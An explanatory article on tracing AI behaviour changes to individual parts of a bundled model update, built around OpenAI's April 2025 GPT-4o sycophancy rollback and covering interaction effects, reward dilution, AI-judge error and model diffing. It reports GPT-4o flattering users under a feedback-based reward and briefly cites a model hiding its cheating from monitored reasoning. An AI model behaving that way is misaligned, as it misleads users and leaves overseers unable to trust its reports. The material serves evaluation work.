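# Attributing metric shifts to individual components of a bundled model update

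## What a model update contains, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bundled update is an AI model release that combines several separately developed changes. OpenAI updates its chat assistant, ChatGPT, in this way. One release may include newer training data, a new way of scoring the model's answers and rewritten standing instructions. Users get all the changes at once, often under the old model name. Sometimes the assistant's behaviour then changes in a way that nobody at the company intended. Attribution means tracing such a shift to one change in the bundle, or to several acting together. It starts with a metric, a number that summarises the behaviour, such as the share of answers in which a grader finds unearned praise.

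In April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The update flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Understanding what could have caused it requires knowing what goes into an update.

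### From base model to assistant

An assistant is built around a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. The developer first trains the network to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting base model can continue a document fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or keep a consistent style. It learns to do so in later rounds of training, together called post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main account of the incident, every major update to GPT-4o involved new post-training.

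Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. OpenAI takes its examples from people and existing models, so one model's mannerisms can pass into the next model's training data.

Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with preference training. The data are pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked better than the other. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, trains directly on the pairs, without a separate model to score responses. In May 2025, OpenAI described its own process as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and did not mention a separate preference stage.

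In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each source of scores is a reward signal. One signal might check whether a piece of arithmetic is right, while another might come from a second model that predicts whether a user would click the thumbs-up button. A developer who uses several signals has to combine them, and the simplest rule is a weighted sum:

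R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

R is the total score for a response, each r is the score from one signal, and each w sets how much that signal counts. These multipliers are also called weights, but the developer chooses them, and they are unrelated to the weights inside the network. OpenAI has not published its signals, its multipliers or the rule that combines them. It says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It also says that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's final behaviour. Adding a signal can therefore change how much the existing ones count, even if nobody changes them.

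A developer can change the rest of the assistant without retraining the model. The system prompt is the set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and an engineer can rewrite it in minutes. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, describes ChatGPT's memory feature as letting the assistant draw on earlier conversations when it composes its next reply. Other parts are settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers or which personality the user picks from a menu.

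Changes of this sort can seriously harm a product. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks about falling quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three unrelated product changes that left the model's weights untouched. One was a default setting: on 4 March Anthropic lowered the model's reasoning effort from high to medium. Another was a system prompt instruction to be less wordy, added on 16 April. Anthropic found that this instruction, combined with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the code, and removed it on 20 April. The changes reached different users on different schedules, and at first Anthropic could not reproduce the reported problems in its own tests.

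Still, training usually affects a model's behavior more than the system prompt does. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a later model, describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than changes in post-training. The effects of a prompt are also much easier to investigate. An engineer can test a prompt line by deleting it and rerunning the same test questions, while testing a reward signal may require repeating a training run without it.

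### Components, configurations and checkpoints

A component is one change in the bundle that the developer could have left out, such as a dataset, a reward signal, or a line in the system prompt. It has to be something the developer could have left out because attribution always compares a model that has the change with one that lacks it. If the old and new versions share the same base model, the base model is not a component of the update, however much it contributes to the assistant's general character.

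A configuration is a choice of which components are on and which are off. The old model has every component off, and the released model has every component on. Three components allow 2³ = 8 configurations, and ten allow 1,024, most of which nobody will ever build. Treating components as simply on or off is a simplification. A reward signal, for example, can have a small or large multiplier, and the fault may lie in the multiplier's size.

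A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Developers save many checkpoints during and after each stage, and can test them later to find out when a behaviour first appeared. A late checkpoint carries the effects of every earlier stage, so it cannot show how the model would behave if one of those stages had been different. A checkpoint also does not include the system prompt, and the same checkpoint may behave differently under different prompts.

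### How the April update came together

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had shipped five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by May 2025. The company usually tested many minor adjustments to the training process independently, combined them into a single model and then evaluated that model for launch. The adjustments in the April 2025 update included "candidate improvements to better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others." This public list is incomplete, so outsiders do not know how many components the update had.

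People outside OpenAI do not know exactly what the named changes were, either. BGR, a technology news site, reproduced part of OpenAI's release note of 25 April, which mentioned optimising when the model saves memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes to make its responses more proactive. The company may have trained the model to decide when to save a memory, or put a rule for this in the software around it. OpenAI did not say which, or at which stage it added the fresher data.

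The component that drew the most attention was an additional reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI defended the idea in general, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with an answer. It is unclear whether this was the first time OpenAI had used these ratings in training. Willison was surprised that the company had apparently never used them this way before, despite collecting them for years. However, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and much shorter public explanation, had three days earlier described thumbs ratings as one of the things the company uses to teach its models. Perhaps older versions used the ratings in some other form, and the April update made them a separate reward signal. Anyone who wants to switch this component off to test its effect has to know whether "off" means no thumbs data or thumbs data in their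 earlier role.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes some of the process. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, and the company narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. It then offered these to some users in A/B tests, which compare versions by giving each to a different group of people. The winning version was called HH internally. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

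This adds a possible cause that no list of HH's ingredients would include. If users like flattery, choosing the most popular of several candidates favours the more flattering one, whatever went into its training. The rejected candidates' recipes differed a little, so scoring each for sycophancy would have given OpenAI some evidence about which ingredients mattered, but it has published no such scores.

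### The review before launch

OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the combined model, using fixed sets of questions to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". A small A/B test then tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

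The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. The A/B result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test's measures included thumbs ratings, which were also the basis of the new reward signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them.

Some of the expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had not instructed them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a sharper warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told them that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees recalled that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals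 from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related subjects, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. OpenAI said that the individual changes had looked beneficial, but it has not disclosed what the separate tests of each change measured. If those tests resembled the final review, they did not measure sycophancy, and a change could have passed all of them while making the model more sycophantic.

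### Rollout, patch and rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April 2025. It watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The prompt patch led to an early theory that the system prompt had caused the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an antidote. OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but Willison (2025) obtained leaked copies from before and after the patch and compared them. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one replaced it with instructions to be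 direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison soon added a correction, noting that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause, that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer, and that the patch was a stopgap until the rollback.

Even without the correction, the patch could not have shown whether the old phrase caused the flattery. It removed that phrase and added an explicit instruction not to flatter in the same edit, and such an instruction may reduce flattery from any source, including a habit acquired in training. The old phrase had long been in use without harm, so it cannot have produced the change alone, but it could have had a new effect on a model whose new training made it readier to follow the user's mood.

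The rollback has a different limitation. It removed every trained change at once, so an improvement afterwards would show that the trouble lay somewhere in the bundle and nothing more specific. It was also not a clean return to the earlier state. In the GPT-5 system card OpenAI recounts that it withdrew the new version and also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in production. If the prompt did not change at launch, and if the later prompt was the one from Sunday night, ChatGPT passed through four configurations in about a week:

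| | Original system prompt | Adjusted system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous weights** | Before 24 April | After the rollback |
| **April weights** | From the rollout until late on 27 April | From the patch until the end of the rollback |

If each combination of old or new weights with the old or new prompt had a sycophancy score, one could estimate how much of the shift came from the weights, how much came from the prompt, and whether the prompt mattered more for one set of weights than for the other. OpenAI has not published these scores. Even with them, one could not separate the effects of the changes that went into the new weights, such as the fresher data and the reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

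The previous version was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who identify it as GG, released in late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the March gains in mathematics, science and coding. Part of the sycophancy that users noticed in April may have arrived a month earlier, and a comparison of HH with GG would miss that part.

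### What OpenAI established and what it only suspected

OpenAI knew first-hand which tests it had run, how they came out, that it had no launch test for sycophancy, and when it shipped and withdrew the model. It was more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined." It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

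These judgements deserve some weight because they come from people who could inspect the training runs. But OpenAI released no results for individual components with them, such as a score for the old model plus the thumbs signal or for the full update without it. Its explanation also changed. McLaughlin pointed to the system message. On 29 April the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and on 2 May it described a combination of changes.

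Later accounts do not settle the question. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that on the Monday of the rollback, teams examined the ingredients of HH and traced the problem to the excessive weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. This is the most definite statement available and may well be right, but it comes without data. The meeting also took place four days before OpenAI published its more cautious account, so the finding is hard to treat as the result of a longer investigation.

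The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, repeats the account of the rollback and the prompt change but gives no results for the individual April changes. By then OpenAI had built a way to measure sycophancy. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. The lower score is good evidence that the company could reduce sycophancy, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways for the comparison to show what increased it in April. If OpenAI still has the April weights and the rejected candidates, it could score those too. Outsiders can test less because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

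A year after the rollback, OpenAI did publish evidence of this kind for a much smaller oddity. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) linked a growing habit of mentioning goblins to one reward signal by comparing the scores that signal gave to responses with and without the word. No comparable evidence is public for the April 2025 update. The thumbs signal may have caused nearly all of the damage, and the early tests may have missed it because they had no measure of it. Several changes may each have contributed a little, or some may have been harmful only in combination with others. All three explanations are consistent with what OpenAI has disclosed, and each would require a different fix.

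## How changes that pass review separately can fail together

Two changes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023), an article by the company's experimentation team, gives an example. One team changes the text of an advertisement from black to red, and another changes its background from grey to red. Customers can read the advertisement with either change alone, but not with both.

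### The term that separate reviews leave out

Give each component a switch, x, which equals 1 when the component is on and 0 when it is off. For a bundle of two components, the score y on some metric is:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

The old model's score is b₀. The first component adds b₁ when it is the only change, and the second adds b₂ when it is the only change. The last coefficient, b₁₂, is the interaction, which affects the score only when both switches are on, because otherwise the product x₁x₂ is zero.

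A developer who checks each change against the old model obtains three scores: b₀, b₀ + b₁ and b₀ + b₂. The interaction is in none of them. More test questions would pin down b₁ and b₂ more precisely, but b₁₂ could still be zero or enormous. To find it, the developer has to score the two changes together and compute

b₁₂ = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

where the subscripts show which switches are on. Epidemiologists use the same expression to study how two exposures jointly cause disease, as VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction*.

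Separate reviews of k components cover only k + 1 of the 2ᵏ configurations, a share that shrinks quickly as the bundle grows. For ten components, they cover 11 of 1,024. Testing the finished bundle adds the configuration that users will get, and can catch a failure if the test measures the right behaviour. The bundle's score also determines the interaction b₁₂ when there are two components, but with more it gives only the total of all the interactions.

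Live experiments have a subtler version of the problem. Suppose two A/B tests run on the same users, and each gives its change to a random half of them. The measured effect of the first change is then b₁ + ½b₁₂, because half the people in each of its groups also have the second change. When the company ships the first change, it will add b₁ if it ships alone, or b₁ + b₁₂ if the second change ships too. Hosseini (2026) argues in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, a paper from LinkedIn, that analysing overlapping tests separately can produce estimates for a launch that nobody could carry out.

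### An invented bundle of three changes

A hypothetical update has three components. U is a reward signal built from user feedback, D is a set of fresher training data, and P is a new line in the system prompt. The developer measures sycophancy as the percentage of test answers that a grader marks as sycophantic. The old model scores 3%, and a new version fails review if it scores more than five percentage points higher.

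| Components on | Sycophancy rate | Points above the old model | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0 | Yes |
| U | 6% | 3 | Yes |
| D | 4% | 1 | Yes |
| P | 5% | 2 | Yes |
| U and D | 10% | 7 | No |
| U and P | 16% | 13 | No |
| D and P | 7% | 4 | Yes |
| U, D and P | 30% | 27 | No |

Each change passes when the developer tests it alone against the old model. From the sum of the individual effects, the developer would forecast 3 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 9% for the full bundle, but the bundle scores 30%.

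With three components, the formula needs a term for each pair and one more for all three together. The pair terms come from the subtraction above. For U and P the result is 16 − 6 − 5 + 3 = 8 points, for U and D it is 3, and for D and P it is 1. Including them raises the forecast to 21%. The last 9 points are a three-way interaction, which appears only when every component is on:

30 = 3 + (3 + 1 + 2) + (3 + 8 + 1) + 9

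U and P might fail together if, for example, P adds an instruction to match the user's tone. The old model could follow that instruction and still disagree with people, but a model that U has already made more agreeable might respond to it with a lot of flattery.

### Why the scale matters

The 9% forecast assumes that a change adds the same number of points whatever the starting rate. An alternative is to work with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The old model's odds of a sycophantic answer are 3 to 97, or about 0.031. U raises them to 6 to 94, multiplying them by 2.06. D multiplies them by 1.35 and P by 1.70. Applying all three multipliers gives odds of 0.146, or a rate of about 12.8%. Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the odds, so that the effects add instead of multiplying.

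The actual 30% is far above both forecasts, so this bundle has an interaction on either scale. But the scale affects which interaction looks most important. In points, the three-way term (9) is slightly larger than the term for U and P (8). In log-odds, the term for U and P (0.56) is much larger than the three-way term (0.20). Engineers who work in points might look for a mechanism that needs all three components, while those who work in log-odds would concentrate on U and P.

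Whether two changes interact at all can depend on the scale. If U and P together had scored 8%, their effects would have added exactly in points but fallen short of the log-odds forecast. At 9.8%, they would have added in log-odds but exceeded the forecast in points. VanderWeele and Knol give an example from a real dataset, in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for those exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for smokers and 4.5% for smokers exposed to asbestos. Adding the two effects predicts a joint risk of 1.5%, and multiplying them predicts 5.8%. The observed risk lies between these predictions, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. They also point out that if both exposures have some effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of these two scales. Saying that two changes "interact" is therefore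 not very informative without saying how their effects would otherwise combine.

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some rescaling of the outcome makes the effects add up. By this definition, every interaction in the invented bundle is removable. The rates 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 16 and 30 can be replaced, in the same order, with the scores 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. U then adds 4, D adds 2 and P adds 3, and the score for each combination is exactly the sum of its parts. But a score of 7 has no clear meaning, and Berrington de González and Cox warn against using a scale that is hard to interpret just to make an interaction disappear. No rescaling that preserves the order of the scores could remove a reversal, which would occur if a prompt line reduced flattery in the old model and increased it in the new one.

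Percentage points are usually better for a release decision because they show how many more sycophantic answers users will receive. VanderWeele and Knol recommend the additive scale in public health for a similar reason. Log-odds can be more useful for understanding what training does, particularly when several reward signals compete.

### Reward dilution

OpenAI believed that the April 2025 changes had together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting GPT-4o's sycophancy. A simple model of reinforcement learning shows how this could happen without anyone altering the primary signal.

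Suppose the developer scores each response y with the usual weighted sum, R(y) = Σ wₖrₖ(y), which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe as common practice. Suppose also that training includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as it often does. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, and p(y) the probability after training. The aim is to maximise:

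Σ p(y)R(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/p₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the price of moving. To find the best p, differentiate with respect to each p(y) under the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, and set the result to zero. This gives log p(y) = log p₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, so:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(Σ wₖrₖ(y)/β)

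*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) gives the formula in this form, for a weighted sum of rewards. The result itself is much older, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and statistical physics. Comparing a flattering response f with a plain response g makes the constant cancel:

log[p(f)/p(g)] = log[p₀(f)/p₀(g)] + Σ wₖ[rₖ(f) − rₖ(g)]/β

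Training therefore shifts the log-odds of flattery by the weighted difference in reward, divided by β.

Now set β to 1 and let the weights always sum to 1. The primary signal scores flattery at −2 relative to a plain response. Each new signal has a weight of 0.25, which comes out of the primary signal's share, and scores flattery at +2. To turn the shifts into rates, suppose that the starting model flatters in 10% of its responses:

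| New signals | Primary signal's weight | Shift in log-odds | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −2 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.75 | −1 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.25 | +1 | 23.2% |

Each new signal alone raises flattery by only 2.4 points and would pass a five-point limit, but all three together raise it by almost 22 points. The signals do not interact on the log-odds scale, where each adds exactly 1 whether or not the others are present. Dilution of this simple kind can make a bundle fail a limit set in points, but it could not explain the invented U, D and P bundle, which also exceeds its log-odds forecast.

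A new signal can cause dilution even if it scores flattering and plain responses alike. It would still take a quarter of the weight from the primary signal and move the shift from −2 to −1.5. Three such signals would move it to −0.5 and raise flattery from 1.5% to 6.3%. This depends on the weights having a fixed sum. If the developer added a neutral signal and left the primary signal's weight at 1, the formula would predict no change in flattery.

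The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula to show that reinforcement learning can change a behaviour only slightly if the starting model almost never or almost always exhibits it. A shift of +1 in log-odds raises a 1% rate to 2.7%, but a 10% rate to 23.2%. New fine-tuning data that made the starting model slightly more flattering could therefore increase the effect, in percentage points, of a reward signal applied afterwards.

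Actual training only approximates the formula, which describes the best possible outcome for a completely flexible model. Flattering responses also differ in their scores, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few with very high rewards can dominate the result, so effects may not simply add, even in log-odds. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often optimizes the easy one regardless of the nominal weights. If flattery is an easy way to earn a thumbs-up, a feedback signal could have more influence than its weight suggests. This example only illustrates OpenAI's account, because testing it would require the company's real weights.

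### How often separate approval fails

The best direct evidence comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and let automated methods update its memory, prompts, skills and tools. In their example of two updates clashing, a prompt update adds Bob to a group that may use the stored bank accounts, and a memory update stores a new account. Bob gets access to the new account only if both updates are made.

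For each pair of updates, Zhang and colleagues tested the old system, each update alone and both together. They kept only the pairs in which the old system and both single updates were safe and the agent still did its tasks well. On a benchmark of banking tasks, 22 of the 157 remaining pairs (14%) were unsafe together. On a much broader benchmark, 19 of 1,243 were (1.5%), perhaps because most of those updates had little to do with each other. A third benchmark had only 11 eligible pairs, two of which were unsafe together. The researchers also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though every single update and every pair was safe, so testing all the pairs would not have caught them.

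Training data can interact just as strongly. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on requests for the name of a bird. In 600 examples, the user was called Michael and the answer was a nineteenth-century bird name no longer in use. After training on these alone, the model wrote like someone from that century in 8.1% of its answers to unrelated questions from Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for users with other names.

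Their explanation is that the first dataset always pairs Michael with the bird-naming task, so the model has no reason to connect the old-fashioned style with Michael in particular until the second dataset provides a contrast. In a similar experiment, the researchers trained for just as long without the added data and saw no effect, so extra training was not the cause. They built these datasets to have a clean contrast, which ordinary data may lack. Still, a reviewer would have seen little wrong after training a model on either dataset separately, or after testing the combined model without mentioning Michael.

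Other evidence suggests that most interactions are modest. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned models on hundreds of mixtures of task types and predicted their accuracy on a task left out of training. For their two main models, predictions that gave each task type its own effect explained about three quarters of the variation in accuracy on new mixtures. Adding every pairwise interaction raised this to about 84%. In a third setting with less data, the interaction terms made the predictions worse. The study measured only accuracy, and a personality trait may behave differently.

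Interactions are rarer still among website experiments. Microsoft checked every pair of A/B tests running on a single day in each of four products. It found no interactions in three products, and in the fourth it found about one for every 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric. These rates are probably a poor guide to model updates. Two website tests may change separate things, such as the order of search results and the layout, but the components of a model update all act on the same responses and often on the same weights.

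### Interaction, accumulation and missed harm

A bundle whose parts all passed review can fail even if the parts don't interact, because small harms can add up. In the invented bundle, the separate effects add up to six points and the limit is five, so it would have failed at 9% even if every interaction were zero. Ten changes that each add one point would all pass separately but together take the old model from 3% to 13%. A developer can guard against this by setting one limit for the whole release and counting each change's effect against it.

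The review may also have missed a change that is harmful by itself. Suppose U alone takes the old model from 3% to 28% on sycophancy, but the developer tested it only on mathematics and coding. If D and P add one point each, the bundle again scores 30%, and removing U fixes nearly all of the problem. Retesting each change alone for sycophancy would expose the mistake. If those tests show only small effects that add up to much less than the bundle's increase, an interaction is the likely explanation.

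The decline of Claude Code in April 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether changes interacted or one was harmful on its own. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic, says the faulty prompt line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The line passed several weeks of internal tests. After users complained, Anthropic deleted prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company blamed the line's combination with other prompt changes, which suggests an interaction, but the line may have been harmful all along and the earlier tests too narrow to detect it. Running the broader evaluation on four prompts, with and without the line and with and without the other changes, would show which explanation is right, but Anthropic has published only the size of the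 drop.

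## Choosing the metric and measuring its noise

The Claude Code case suggests that a developer who wants to trace a shift to a component first needs a metric that shows the shift. The developer also needs to know how much that metric varies when nothing relevant has changed.

### Fixing the comparison

"The old model" and "the new model" should each mean one checkpoint with one system prompt, one set of tools and memory settings, and one level of reasoning effort. Sorting ChatGPT's answers from April 2025 into "before" and "after" by date alone could have put answers from several combinations of weights and prompt in the same group.

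The test prompts have to stay the same too. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that does this for text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. The tool generates a test set once and stores its hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. It also saves each accepted version's outputs to compare with the next version's. In one trial, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among examples that both versions classified correctly, the share that passed a stability check with extra spaces inserted fell from 69% to 45%.

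The way a developer picks prompts can also bias the metric. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) discusses an earlier study of models that became broadly harmful after training on insecure code. The rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. A developer who builds a test from user complaints risks the same bias. Those prompts are in the test because the new model failed on them, so the old model would probably look better even if the two were equally sycophantic overall. Using new prompts on the same subjects avoids this.

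Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average compliance rate for the models based on Llama but had no discernible effect on those based on Mistral. Someone who tests the old and new models at different temperatures can therefore mistake an effect of temperature for an effect of training.

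### Turning a personality into a rate

To measure an impression such as "the personality changed", the developer has to define an event that two readers of the same answer would usually agree on. For sycophancy, a prompt might present a plan with a serious flaw, with an answer counted as sycophantic if it endorses the plan without mentioning the flaw. The metric is then the percentage of answers that do so. Some prompts should present sound plans, because a model that criticised everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

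This test covers only one kind of sycophancy. Other kinds include dropping a correct answer when the user objects and encouraging someone to send an angry message. A component could affect only one kind, and results can differ between sycophancy tests even on which training stage is responsible. It is safer to report each kind separately before averaging them.

The rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 20% of emotional conversations and 1% of coding requests. A test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 10.5%, but users see a rate of about 2% if only one real conversation in twenty is emotional. The equal mix is still better for detecting a change.

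A metric can also measure how a model talks about a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating on the task fell by 61%, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

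### Checking the AI judge

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so developers usually have another language model, the judge, score them. They need to record the judge's exact version and instructions, since an update to it can change every score. If the judge has to change, they can keep the comparison fair by rescoring stored answers from both models with the new judge.

To find out how often the judge is wrong, people label a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the judge by two numbers estimated from such a sample. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly sycophantic answers that the judge flags, and specificity, q₀, is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is θ, the judge will report on average:

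observed rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a corrected rate:

θ = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 96%. When the true rate of unacceptable answers is 3%, the measured rate is about 6.4%, and most of the flagged answers are acceptable. When the true rate is 6%, the measured rate is 8.9%, so a real increase of three points is measured as about 2.4.

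Correcting a low rate takes many human labels. With 200 acceptable answers in the human-labeled sample, the estimated specificity has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of about 1.4 points. That alone gives a corrected rate of 3% a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the judge makes the same errors on both models, most of this uncertainty cancels when the developer subtracts one corrected rate from the other.

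The judge's error rates may differ between the two models, however. Suppose both models are sycophantic in 3% of their answers, but the new one writes more warmly, and the judge's specificity falls from 96% on the old model's answers to 93% on the new one's. The judge then reports a rate of 9.3% for the new model, nearly three points higher than for the old one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem and gives a biology example in which the judge's accuracy differed greatly between two models, and several correction methods ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Each model therefore needs its own human-labelled sample, at least until the developer has checked that the error rates are similar. The final interval should cover uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the test prompts.

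Percent agreement can mislead when the behaviour being measured is rare. If 3% of answers are sycophantic, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and would give that judge a score of zero. The judge that Fraser and colleagues used, a small model trained on 2,640 human-labelled examples, had a kappa of 0.81 in its original validation. Consistent scores can also mislead, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. When Schreiber and Goldstein scored 100 answers repeatedly with Claude Haiku 4.5, 94% of the scores were identical across runs, but Haiku's kappa with a second AI judge was only 0.65.

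### Shifts nobody thought to test for

Predefined metrics don't help if they don't measure the behaviour that changed. OpenAI's launch tests, for example, didn't measure sycophancy. Model diffing searches for unexpected changes by giving the same prompts to two models and looking for systematic differences between their answers.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two model diffing methods, neither of which requires access to the weights of the models being compared.

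In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists how they differ. Software groups similar remarks from different prompts, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The majority of remarks in a group determines which model the hypothesis points to. The researchers discarded a group if fewer than 65% of its remarks pointed to the same model.

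The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to recognisable things, such as a topic or a type of punctuation. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the answers from both models, and the method picks out features that are active much more often for one model's answers than for the other's. Gemini then turns these features into hypotheses.

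Kempf and colleagues generated hypotheses from answers to 1,000 prompts drawn from real chatbot conversations and tested them on another 500. An AI judge saw each pair of answers in random order and picked the one that showed the hypothesised behaviour more strongly, if either did. It was not told which model the hypothesis favoured. The researchers scored the hypotheses on five measures. Frequency was how often the judge could apply a hypothesis to a pair, and accuracy was how often the judge's pick in those cases came from the expected model. Other language models rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was. The last measure was the share of hypotheses that the judge accepted on the data used to generate them.

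The three pairs of models tested with both methods included Qwen-2.5-7B and a version of it fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found the harmful advice. The language-model method's hypothesis about this had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, since few ordinary conversations called for financial advice. That method also found that the fine-tuned model wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens (fragments of text) compared with the original model's 496.

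The second pair was a Gemma model and a version fine-tuned to assume that the user was female. Both methods missed the assumption and found only side effects of the training, such as less detailed answers. The fine-tuned model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts, so neither method could find it in the text.

The third pair, the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview, was closest to an ordinary update. Both methods detected more tables in the preview's answers, a change Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

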